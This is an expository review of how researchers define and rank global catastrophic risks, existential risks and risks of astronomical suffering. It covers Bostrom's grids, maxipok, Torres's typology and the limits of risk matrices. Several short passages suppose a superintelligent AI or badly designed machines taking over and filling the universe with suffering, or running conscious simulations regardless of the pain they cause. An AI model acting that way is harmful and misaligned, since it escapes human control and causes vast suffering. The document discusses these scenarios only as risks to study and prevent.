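Baum and Barrett object to every fixed threshold, arguing that nothing important changes at the number. The word "global" does not help much either, because a small disaster can be geographically global. Their example is a terrorist attack at a tourist site that kills one visitor from each continent.

They prefer a definition from a 2014 paper by Baum and Handoh, in which a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and causes a significant, undesirable change in its state. Under this definition, a drought might kill many people without becoming a global catastrophe if trade continued and food reserves lasted. A smaller shock might qualify if it brought down systems that people everywhere rely on. The disadvantage of this definition is that resilience is hard to measure before a system fails.

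Baum and Barrett find the resilience definition more meaningful than a death toll but note that it does not cover long-term effects. They suggest that the most precise term would be "permanent catastrophe", meaning any event that permanently lowers the total well-being of the people alive at each later time. This definition has no minimum size, and they accept that a single death could count if its effects never faded. Their position is consistent but far from the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe".

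Specialists in biological dangers also chose a test based on people's ability to cope. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2017 definition by Schoch-Spana and colleagues as widely accepted. It covers biological events that could lead to sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster beyond the collective power of governments and the private sector to control. The word "sudden" is a weakness, because a disease that spread slowly and disabled people over decades might do as much harm. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk have looked at whether transmissible chronic diseases could qualify.

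Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* for the Global Challenges Foundation a year before the 10% report. They started from the other end of the scale, looking for dangers whose worst outcome would be infinite for all practical purposes, meaning a threat to human civilisation or possibly to all human life. Their twelve include extreme climate change, nuclear war, a global pandemic, artificial intelligence and bad global governance in the future. They left out tsunamis and chemical pollution because the impact was too limited, and nearby gamma-ray bursts because nobody could do anything about them. The list is therefore partly a guide to where action might help, and a danger missing from it is not necessarily small.

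Pamlin and Armstrong do not expect any of the twelve risks to have an infinite impact directly, and they think some physically could not. They worry that each is large enough to push social and ecological systems past the point where they remain stable. A collapse might then continue until the world settled into a new, much worse state. A global pandemic could start that process even if most people survived the disease. The threshold here is a point in a chain of events, whereas on Bostrom and Ćirković's grid it is the size of the final harm.

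In 2018, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a colour-coded scale modelled on the Torino Scale. Its colours depend mainly on the probability of each danger over the next century. The scale can help communicate which risks deserve attention, but it does not establish how much harm makes a catastrophe global.

The United States put the term into law in 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which, as Sundaram and Mani quote it, covers consequences severe enough to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". The act requires federal disaster planning to take such risks into account. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, impacts from space and new technologies, though Sundaram and Mani find the criteria for choosing them unclear. The quoted passage gives no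 death toll or sum of money, and the "or" before "significant harm" appears to make the destruction of critical infrastructure enough on its own. The lack of a death toll may help disaster planning, since officials do not have to predict how many people would die before they start to prepare.

### Definitions in use in 2025

| Definition | Least harm that counts | Deaths needed among 8.2 billion people |
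|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, 1999 | Death of a quarter of humanity | About 2 billion |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion in losses | 10 million is clearly enough |
| Baum and Handoh, 2014 | Damage beyond the resilience of the global human system | No figure |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2016 | Death of 10% of humanity | 820 million |
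| Schoch-Spana and colleagues, 2017 (biological events only) | Disaster beyond the control of governments and the private sector | No figure |
| Kemp and colleagues, 2022 | Death of 25% of humanity and severe disruption of critical systems | About 2 billion |
| US act, 2022 | Systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilisation | No figure |
| Sundaram and Mani, 2025 | Death of 10% of humanity, or a change in its future trajectory | 820 million, or no figure |

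None of these has become standard. *Extinction of the human species*, published in 2025, gives both 10 million deaths and 10% as examples of thresholds without endorsing either. Sundaram and Mani call the 2008 definition the most widely used in the field, but a few pages later they describe the 10% threshold as the predominant one. Both may be true if researchers tend to quote the older definition but have the larger number in mind. The 25% threshold was not in wide use at the time of their review.

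The broader term has also remained less common in academic writing. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database for publications up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Some of the 455 probably have nothing to do with humanity's survival, because people also write about existential risks to an industry. The search also missed the many reports and forum posts outside academic journals.

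In their review, Sundaram and Mani count an event as a global catastrophe if it meets the 10% figure or alters humanity's future trajectory, provided that recovery is possible and the event is less severe than an existential one. Under this definition, an asteroid impact that killed everyone would not count. This departs from the 2008 grid and from their own introduction, where existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks. Readers of an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe this century therefore need to know whether it includes extinction and whether its threshold is 10 million deaths or 820 million.

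## The 2013 grid and outcomes worse than extinction

The 2008 grid has a single row for every harm that outlasts the people now alive. A three-century dark age and a permanent loss would both go in that row, although humanity could still have a good future after the dark age. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) split the row in two. His third grid has five levels of scope and three of severity.

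| Scope | Population that the harm affects |
|---|---|
| **Pan-generational** | All, or almost all, future generations |
| **Trans-generational** | Numerous generations |
| **Global** | All of humanity, or a large part of it |
| **Local** | A region or a distinct group |
| **Personal** | One person |

The three levels of severity are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. The first two mean much the same as in 2008. "Crushing" replaces "terminal" and covers harms that kill people or permanently and drastically reduce their quality of life. Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

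Suppose a tyranny took over the world and ruined the life of everyone under it. On the 2013 grid, the harm would be global if the tyranny collapsed after thirty years, trans-generational if it lasted three hundred, and pan-generational, and therefore existential, if it never ended. In 2002, Bostrom had to separate such cases by severity, so he called a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years endurable. The 2013 grid mostly treats duration as part of scope, so severity describes how bad life is while the harm lasts. The separation is incomplete, because a crushing harm short of death has to be permanent. Torres's objection to the 2008 grid, that permanence appears on both axes, therefore applies here as well.

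The 2013 grid also defines severity as how badly a harm affects the population, whereas the 2002 definition referred to each individual in the group. The newer definition is closer to how Bostrom had already been using the idea, but it still doesn't make clear which column a plague belongs in if it kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild.

### How the terms changed

| | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
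|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of cells** | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| **Name for how badly a harm hurts** | Intensity | Intensity | Severity |
| **Name for scope, harm and probability together** | Magnitude | Severity | Seriousness |
| **Worst level of harm** | Terminal | Terminal | Crushing |
| **Widest scope** | Global | Trans-generational | Pan-generational |

"Severity" is the word most likely to mislead, because its 2008 sense takes probability into account and its 2013 sense does not. An extinction event with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening could have low severity in the 2008 sense, but its severity in the 2013 sense is crushing. "Crushing" is a better name than "terminal" because the column has always included outcomes other than death.

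Bostrom also changed the definition of existential risk again in 2013. The second half of the 2008 definition was about quality of life. The new one returned to humanity's potential, now its potential for "desirable" development, and counted extinction only if it was "premature". If humanity achieved a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out because the universe ran down, Bostrom would call that an existential success.

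Bostrom had also become warier of the broad category that he and Ćirković named in 2008. He now listed research on global catastrophic risks "that involve little or no existential risk" among the ways new money for the field might be misdirected.

Bostrom still leaves probability out of the cells, but he argues that when an analysis finds a very small risk, most of the risk may lie in the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a fatal error, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of error alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Bostrom also reports that people who had studied existential risk as a whole typically estimated it at 10–20% for this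 century, and that these estimates depended heavily on subjective judgement.

### The value assumptions

Judging how serious a risk is requires a standard for how bad its outcome would be, and Bostrom made his standard explicit in 2013. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what people do now. He calls this a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and says the assumptions could be relaxed.

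Much of the grid does not depend on utilitarian assumptions. Utilitarians and non-utilitarians can agree that a fatal car crash is a personal, crushing harm. Adding lives together starts to matter when one compares rows, because it makes the badness of a genocide proportional to the number of victims.

The assumption about people who do not yet exist matters most in the top corner of the grid. Extinction kills everyone alive at the time, which is a global, crushing harm. It is pan-generational only if people who will never be born count as affected. Someone who thinks such people lose nothing would therefore move extinction down two rows, to global. A permanent tyranny would stay where it is, because its future victims would exist and suffer under it.

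Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war also eliminates all later generations, and with them what might be almost all of human history. He believed most people hold the opposite view. Bostrom conservatively estimates what would be lost by assuming that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). The estimate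 leaves out settlements in space and minds running on computers, which would make the numbers vastly larger.

Bostrom also gives reasons for avoiding existential catastrophe that do not depend on this arithmetic. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and the hope of a more just society. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically limit it. It would also frustrate many strong preferences of people now alive, and perhaps break a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. These reasons can make preventing extinction important, but none of them implies a factor of a million. Bostrom acknowledges that the priority varies between moral theories, and cites James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out as long as it is not too soon.

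### The four classes of 2013

Bostrom also replaced his 2002 classes of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The new classes depend on "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could build any possible machine quickly and easily, even if it has not done so.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Closest class in 2002 |
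|---|---|---|
| **Human extinction** | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| **Permanent stagnation** | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| **Flawed realisation** | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Shriek, and some whimpers |
| **Subsequent ruination** | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments ruin them permanently | Other whimpers |

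Slow extinction through falling fertility had no obvious place in the 2002 scheme, because a bang had to be relatively sudden and a crunch required human life to continue. In the new set, it counts as human extinction if it happens before maturity.

In 2002, Bostrom classed two scenarios as "whimpers": competition that gradually drives out everything people value, and conquest by aliens in the distant future. His 2013 classification separates them by when the trouble begins. The first became a flawed realisation, in the subclass "ephemeral realisation", because the mature civilisation would have been unable to coordinate from the start and would be bound to decline. Alien conquest belongs under subsequent ruination, since nothing need have been wrong with the civilisation before the aliens arrived.

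Stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its technology and never regains it. In plateauing, progress stops somewhere above today's level but far below maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks it. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers until humanity dies out without having reached maturity. Bostrom points out that recurrent collapse needs a peculiar cause, one strong enough to bring down civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everyone. The cause must also keep having this effect even though each new civilisation starts from different conditions and may have learned from the previous one. The longer the period considered, the less likely the cycle is to last through it.

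"Human extinction" is a slightly misleading name for the first class, because Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. If people changed themselves so much that they were no longer biologically *Homo sapiens*, he would not necessarily consider it a catastrophe. He also imagines machines without conscious experience replacing biological intelligence. That future might be rich and technically capable, but no conscious being would be there to enjoy it. It would count as a flawed realisation, even though every biological human could be dead.

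The 2002 paper's example of an AI that turns the solar system into a giant calculator probably belongs there too, since "intelligent" in the 2013 definition means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Counting only the first of the four classes would therefore miss some of the ways AI could kill everyone.

Replacing "posthumanity" with "technological maturity" reduces the scheme's dependence on transhumanist ideals but does not remove it. Whether a civilisation has reached maturity is, at least in principle, a factual question, but calling it a catastrophe never to get there requires a value judgement. Bostrom argues that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He even suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe, a view that people who think such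 transformations undesirable would not consider neutral.

According to Bostrom, purely descriptive criteria define extinction and stagnation, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require value judgements. Few people would dispute that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with powerful technology unused, had wasted humanity's potential. Other judgements are much harder. To illustrate this, he imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that only seemed best.

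Unlike Bostrom's 2002 paper, his 2013 paper counts premature extinction as an existential catastrophe even if it would be relatively benign on some theories of value. This change makes extinction easier to identify, but it fits poorly with the paper's statement that a risk is something people evaluate negatively. Bostrom resolves this only loosely, by saying that existential catastrophes will probably be bad in most cases.

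Some flawed realisations are also hard to see as crushing. One of Bostrom's examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other ingredient of the best possible future. Nobody in it has to have a bad life, yet he describes all four classes as pan-generational and crushing. That makes sense only if the harm is the distance between that future and a much better one. Readers of the 2013 severity scale have to infer this comparison, which the 2008 definition included explicitly.

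Subsequent ruination is in the list mainly for completeness. Bostrom thinks people today can do nothing about it except reach maturity safely. By then humanity might have settled many planets, discovered most dangerous technologies, and gained superintelligent advice. The probability of later ruin still affects the value of preventing disasters now, because saving humanity from extinction is worth less if something else will probably ruin its future.

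### Maxipok

Bostrom's rule for action, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He first proposed it in 2002, and the 2013 version is nearly the same.

Suppose a government can choose between two programmes. The first gives humanity a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The second gives it an 89% chance and would also make the next century much richer. Under Maxipok, the government should choose the first, because the rule sorts outcomes only into OK and not OK and gives no weight to differences within each group. Later critics have challenged this simplification.

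Ordinary good works still matter under maxipok. Bostrom argues that saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower total existential risk, and that this indirect effect would matter more than the direct benefit. Someone following the rule would therefore want to know whether a vaccination programme made the world more stable, as well as how many people it saved.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Some existential risk always remains, because a change in the state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach the Earth at any moment and destroy it. Extinction is therefore the worst possible outcome of every action, so maximin would recommend doing whatever is best if extinction is about to happen, which Bostrom says amounts to partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok still gives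 people a reason to reduce the other risks.

Bostrom calls the rule at best a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. In 2013 he also limits it to "impersonal" action, taken out of concern for humankind as a whole, which leaves room for what people owe to their families or to those they have promised to help. He adds in a footnote that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with infinite amounts and extremely small chances. The problem with small chances affects his own arithmetic, which multiplies an enormous number of lives by a tiny change in probability.

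He is more cautious about politics than in 2002, when he defended a pre-emptive strike in an extreme case. He now warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify self-serving aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk. Maxipok does not prevent this if the people applying it misjudge the probabilities.

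Bostrom gives a second argument for preventing existential catastrophe that relies less on large numbers. He argues that people may be deeply confused about what is valuable, so they should preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns. He distinguishes this from keeping the world as it is, comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could stay up longer by burning just enough fuel to hover, but it would eventually crash, so it is better to burn fuel faster and reach space.

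### Beyond the corner

Bostrom keeps the two extensions from 2008 in brackets, beyond the top right-hand corner of the grid. "Cosmic" scope covers disasters that would also prevent intelligent life from arising far beyond Earth, and "hellish" severity covers states worse than death, such as a horrible incurable disease. He sets both aside in a footnote.

Researchers at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, took up outcomes worse than extinction, writing about risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks. The institute was part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and it gave special weight to preventing suffering. The institute's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013.

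Max Daniel used the grid to introduce s-risks to newcomers in *S-risks* (2017), the written version of a conference talk. It begins with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man wants an uploaded human mind, Greta, to run her owner's house. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel is concerned about suffering like hers multiplied by many orders of magnitude. The story has only one victim, so it does not depict an s-risk.

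In his version of the grid, s-risks have "the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity". They exceed extinction in scope because they threaten sentient life throughout the universe, and in severity because they bring about things that people want to avoid as well as removing everything of value. But he also describes them as roughly as severe as factory farming, on a larger scale. Suffering that severe is enough for his argument, though worse is imaginable, so "largest possible severity" is a stronger claim than he needs.

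Daniel's cosmic row also differs from Bostrom's in that it measures how much suffering a disaster creates, rather than what the disaster prevents. A collapse of empty space that spread at the speed of light and destroyed all life in its path would be cosmic in Bostrom's sense, but it would not create astronomical suffering. Conversely, an s-risk might not affect intelligent life on other planets at all.

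Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, drew a smaller grid with a hellish column:

| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction risks | Global hellscape |
| **Personal** | Stolen car | Death | Extended torture followed by death |

The columns take "terminal" from Bostrom's 2002 paper and "hellish" from his 2013 grid. A podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, combines the terms differently. Its introduction to an interview with Kaj Sotala includes a question about risks that are "transgenerational in scope and hellish in severity".

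Sotala and Gloor support the new column with evidence that people regard some conditions as worse than death. In a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, a majority said this of incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, and being unable to get out of bed. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients might not have experienced these conditions, so they add that some people who are in such conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal. This is reasonably good evidence for the personal row, but it does not show that a whole civilisation could be worse than none, which also depends on how one weighs its miserable lives against its happy ones.

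They also say that by putting no examples in the column, Bostrom implied that extinction was still the worst outcome. But he wrote only that he would not explore the possibility, and his wording, "at least" crushing, allows for worse harms.

### How astronomical suffering could happen

Such an outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, and Daniel thinks deliberate cruelty accounts for only a tiny part of the risk. People might create large numbers of artificial minds that can suffer but cannot communicate, without noticing their suffering. A superintelligent system with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might run conscious simulations for research or use subprograms that learn from pain. Conflict is another possible cause. In the story, the man hurts Greta to make her obey, not because he values her suffering for its own sake.

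Artificial minds could greatly increase the number of beings who might suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that one star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small proportion of those minds were miserable, their suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The argument depends on whether computers can have experiences. Daniel says most current views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle, which makes the possibility worth considering but gives little indication of how likely it is.

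Factory farming is the usual precedent for s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that farmers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Using animals as a precedent widens the scope axis from people to all beings that can suffer. Bostrom's 2013 paper allows for this in a footnote, where he says that if humanity may have a duty to help suffering animals, reaching technological maturity without doing so could count as a flawed realisation.

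### Three definitions

The three works from the institute define the risk in slightly different ways:

| Source | Suffering that counts | Standard of comparison | Relation to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Althaus and Gloor, 2016, revised 2019** | "Cosmically significant amounts" | Expected future suffering that people can influence | A separate class that can overlap |
| **Daniel, 2017** | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale | All suffering on Earth so far | A subclass, with a later qualification |
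| **Sotala and Gloor, 2017** | Severe suffering on an astronomical scale | All suffering on Earth so far | The worst cases are existential risks |

The most important difference between the definitions is their standard of comparison. Daniel and Sotala and Gloor use all suffering on Earth so far, which is a very large but fixed amount, while the revised definition by Althaus and Gloor uses the suffering expected in the future. If humanity spread through thousands of galaxies, many events could exceed all past suffering on Earth while adding only slightly to the total expected in so large a future. Those events would be s-risks under the older definitions, but perhaps not under the revised one. The revised definition picks out what matters most among the things people can still change. Under it, an event can also stop being an s-risk because researchers have become more pessimistic about everything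 else. Daniel's page now opens with the revised definition, while the talk below it keeps the older one.

Sotala and Gloor also distinguish three kinds of outcome. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", only a fraction of the population suffers terribly at some point, but the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", more people at some point have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", this is still true when counting everyone who will ever live.

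They explain the last two with a simple calculation in which a happy life counts as +1, an unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. A world with four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones scores −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world. That world might still be acceptable if later centuries were happy enough to make up for it. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, could accept either of the first two outcomes in exchange for enough happiness elsewhere, but not the third. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can compensate for torture would reject all three.

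The calculation is crude because it counts mild unhappiness and lifelong torture the same. It also shows that the categories do not match the definition of an s-risk. A world of ten billion people with slightly more unhappy lives than happy ones is a net suffering outcome, but its suffering is far from astronomical.

### Whether s-risks are existential risks

Some existential risks are also s-risks. If badly designed machines took over and filled the reachable universe with misery forever, they would create astronomical suffering and destroy humanity's potential for a desirable future. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe without creating suffering on that scale.

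Althaus and Gloor give an example of the reverse, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings in which an event creates another 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The victims would vastly outnumber everyone who has ever lived, but there would be ten billion happy beings for each of them. Almost all of humanity's potential would be intact, so they call the event an s-risk and not an existential risk. They add in a footnote that it does reduce humanity's potential in a weak sense, because the victims could have been happy too. The definition of existential risk, however, requires a drastic reduction.

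Daniel originally presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risk and still introduces them that way. A qualification from June 2019 describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thought the happiness outweighed the suffering might regard this as humanity achieving its full potential, so the s-risk would not be an existential risk. It would be both an s-risk and an existential risk to anyone who thought that no good future could contain so much suffering.

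*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, keeps the simpler classification. It counts s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition because they threaten to curtail humanity's potential. The worst s-risks do threaten this, but all of them do only if one's values make any astronomical amount of suffering a drastic loss, however much happiness accompanies it. As the definitions are written, s-risks and existential risks overlap, but neither class contains the other.

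The classification matters in practice because preventing extinction does not necessarily prevent astronomical suffering. Daniel points out that disaster shelters might help humanity survive but would not directly make the future better for those who live in it. In his toy example of the opposite case, engineers ensure that a superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction but would end any suffering the AI was causing. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value as separate dangers, partly because reducing one may increase another.

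Daniel also rejects the argument that people should work on s-risks first because they are the worst risks. He says priority depends on scope and severity but also on how likely an outcome is, whether anyone can prevent it, and how many people are already trying. He thinks s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they need no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect. But this shows only that the two dangers share some causes. Getting from a powerful AI to astronomical suffering takes further steps, which could still make s-risks much less likely than extinction.

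## What the grids can and cannot rank

The lower three levels of scope on the 2008 grid (personal, local and global) describe how far a harm spreads, but the top level, trans-generational, also describes how long it lasts. Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, objected to mixing the two in two essays in early 2015. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) gives the example of a harmful but survivable mutation in the cells that produce eggs or sperm. It might affect only one person at any one time, but that person's descendants could go on inheriting it indefinitely. The grid has no cell for a harm that is personal, endurable and lasting.

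Scope is supposed to measure how many people a harm affects, so a defender of the grid could classify a mutation that troubles one family for a thousand years as local by counting all the descendants together. That would put the mutation in the same cell as a two-year recession.

Torres's objection that permanence appears on both axes is less serious, since the repetition causes no problems. But the definition of "terminal" also oddly lets people survive a terminal harm. Torres would reserve the word for the end of a life or a lineage, which is closer to its dictionary meaning, and call everything survivable endurable. This is tidier, but it moves two of Bostrom's examples of terminal harm, a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement, into the endurable column alongside a stolen car.

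Torres also argues that "imperceptible" belongs inside "endurable", because people can endure a harm they barely notice. This is true of the words' ordinary meanings, but Bostrom and Ćirković define an endurable harm as a significant one, so their two levels do not overlap.

### Torres's replacement

Torres proposed splitting scope in two. Spatial scope is how many people a harm affects at a given moment, and temporal scope is how far its effects reach through time. With three levels of spatial scope, two of temporal scope and two of severity, there are twelve types of risk. Torres's examples include these:

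| | Lasts a few generations at most | Lasts much longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal, endurable** | Survivable skin cancer | Survivable inherited mutation |
| **Local, endurable** | Superstorm Sandy in New York | The bombing of Hiroshima |
| **Global, endurable** | Volcanic winter after the Toba super-eruption | Permanent worldwide tyranny |
| **Global, terminal** | Ageing | An engineered pandemic that kills everyone |

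The mutation now fits in the grid, and ageing can be placed without a question mark. Torres also suggests drawing each risk as a dot, with more probable risks drawn more opaque, so that one diagram could show all the parts of a risk.

The right-hand column is unclear because Torres uses "trans-generational" in two senses. In the January essay, Torres counts Hiroshima as trans-generational because several generations have dealt with the effects, but in the February essay Torres defines the word as roughly "permanent" or "irreversible". A three-century dark age fits only the first sense. Bostrom had already separated such cases from permanent ones in 2013 by adding the pan-generational level, which Torres sets aside in a footnote.

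The new typology also creates a problem that the 2008 grid avoided. Torres counts any event of global scope as a global catastrophic risk. Because the typology has no "imperceptible" column, that would include global warming by a thousandth of a degree.

Existential risks also do not correspond exactly to a set of types. Torres counts all risks that are global, terminal and permanent as existential, but only the worst of those that are global, endurable and permanent. Where the boundary falls within the second type depends on how one defines an existential catastrophe.

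### Which cells outrank which

The axes imply a rule for ranking the cells, though Bostrom did not give a formal one. A cell outranks another if it is at least as high on both axes and higher on at least one. Genocide outranks a recession, which has the same scope but is less severe, and a fatal car crash, which is equally severe but affects fewer people.

The six cells of the 2002 grid form 15 pairs, and this rule settles 12 of them. It leaves three unranked:

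- a recession and a fatal car crash
- the thinning of the ozone layer and a fatal car crash
- the thinning of the ozone layer and genocide

Damage to the ozone layer affects more people than a car crash or a genocide, but it harms each of them less. Most people would say it is worse than one car crash, but they would be relying on what they know about the numbers involved, rather than on the grid. Comparing it with genocide is harder. Someone who adds up harms across people might decide that a slightly higher risk of skin cancer for billions outweighs the destruction of a people with very few members. Someone else who thinks no number of small harms can add up to a genocide would disagree, and both could accept the grid as it stands.

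Numbering the levels does not help rank the remaining pairs. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that adding or multiplying the ranks of an ordinal scale has no defined meaning. If the rows of the 2002 grid are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and the columns 1 and 2, multiplying row by column gives genocide a score of 4 and the ozone layer 3. Numbering the rows 1, 2 and 5 preserves their order but gives the ozone layer a score of 5, which puts it above genocide. The 12 ranked pairs keep their order under any positive numbering that preserves the order of the levels.

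Finer distinctions leave a larger share of the pairs unranked:

| | Cells or types | Pairs | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2002 grid** | 6 | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| **2008 grid** | 12 | 66 | 18 (27%) |
| **2013 grid** | 15 | 105 | 30 (29%) |
| **Torres's typology** | 12 | 66 | 24 (36%) |

Even when the grid ranks two risks, the ranking can mislead if their cells share a row or a column. The killing of all 500 members of a people and a recession in a country of 300 million are both local, so the rule treats their scope as equal, although the recession affects 600,000 times as many people. Most readers would still call the genocide worse, but the word "local" hides the judgement they make about severity and numbers.

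The existential cell outranks every other cell on all three of Bostrom's grids because it is in the top corner, but this depends on where the severity axis ends. If the 2008 grid includes the "hellish" column that Bostrom and Ćirković suggested, a hellish harm to all future generations outranks human extinction. Hellish harms to one person, to one group or to everyone now alive cannot be ranked against extinction, because they are more severe but narrower in scope.

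A hellish fate for all future generations would still count as existential under Bostrom's 2013 definition, but that does not settle how to rank hellish fates that affect fewer people. The rule alone does not even determine whether human extinction is worse than the endless torture of one person. Anyone who thinks no fate is worse than death can leave the hellish column empty, and extinction then keeps its rank.

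### Adding probability

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treats a likely danger as more serious than an unlikely one of the same size, and a danger whose likelihood people can greatly change as more serious than one they can hardly affect. The grid cells don't include either factor.

One hypothetical risk, A, has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. Another, B, has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, after which the world recovers. Baum describes global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude "regardless of their probability", and both qualify. On the 2008 grid, A goes in the existential cell and B in the cell for global, endurable harms, so A ranks above B.

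Multiplying deaths by probability reverses the order. A causes 8,000 expected deaths and B causes 100,000. But A would also prevent all later generations from existing, and the comparison changes again if those lives count:

| Future lives that extinction would prevent | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B |
|---|---|---|
| **None counted** | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| **92 billion** | 100,000 | 100,000 |
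| **500 trillion** | About 500 million | 100,000 |
| **10¹⁶** | About 10 billion | 100,000 |

The last row uses Bostrom's conservative figure from 2013. The 500 trillion figure, which Beard and Torres cite, is Carl Sagan's estimate of how many people could still be born if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years. The break-even figure of 92 billion is much smaller than either. If the population stayed at 8 billion and everyone lived for a century, that many people would be born in about 1,150 years.

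Whether to count those lives depends on value assumptions of the kind Bostrom set out in 2013. Beard and Torres trace his approach partly to "totalist" utilitarianism and contrast it with the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that utilitarians favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. On Narveson's view, the top row of the table is the right one to use, and B is more than twelve times as large as A.

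Giving future people even a little weight can be enough to change the ranking. If each future life counted for a hundred-thousandth of a present one, 10¹⁶ of them would add 100,000 to A's expected loss and put it slightly ahead of B. For this reason, Bostrom and Ćirković note that in many theories that add up value, "minimise existential risk" can replace "maximise expected value" for all practical purposes. This conclusion depends on the moral theory and the assumed size of the future, and the grid cannot replace either for a reader who rejects it.

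The example also depends on B doing no lasting damage. Suppose that B, if it happened, had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leading to human extinction. Then B would carry the same one-in-a-million risk of extinction as A, in addition to the 100,000 expected deaths, and would be the larger risk however many future lives one counted. Classifying B only by its most likely outcome would miss this.

The larger risk is not necessarily the better one to work on. If nobody could change the probability of the larger risk, A, but a vaccine could halve the probability of the smaller risk, B, money for the vaccine would do more good. Bostrom and Ćirković make a similar point about research, saying that a scientist who solves a fairly unimportant problem may achieve more than one who fails to solve an important one.

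### Cox's results on risk matrices

Risk matrices do have a probability axis, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

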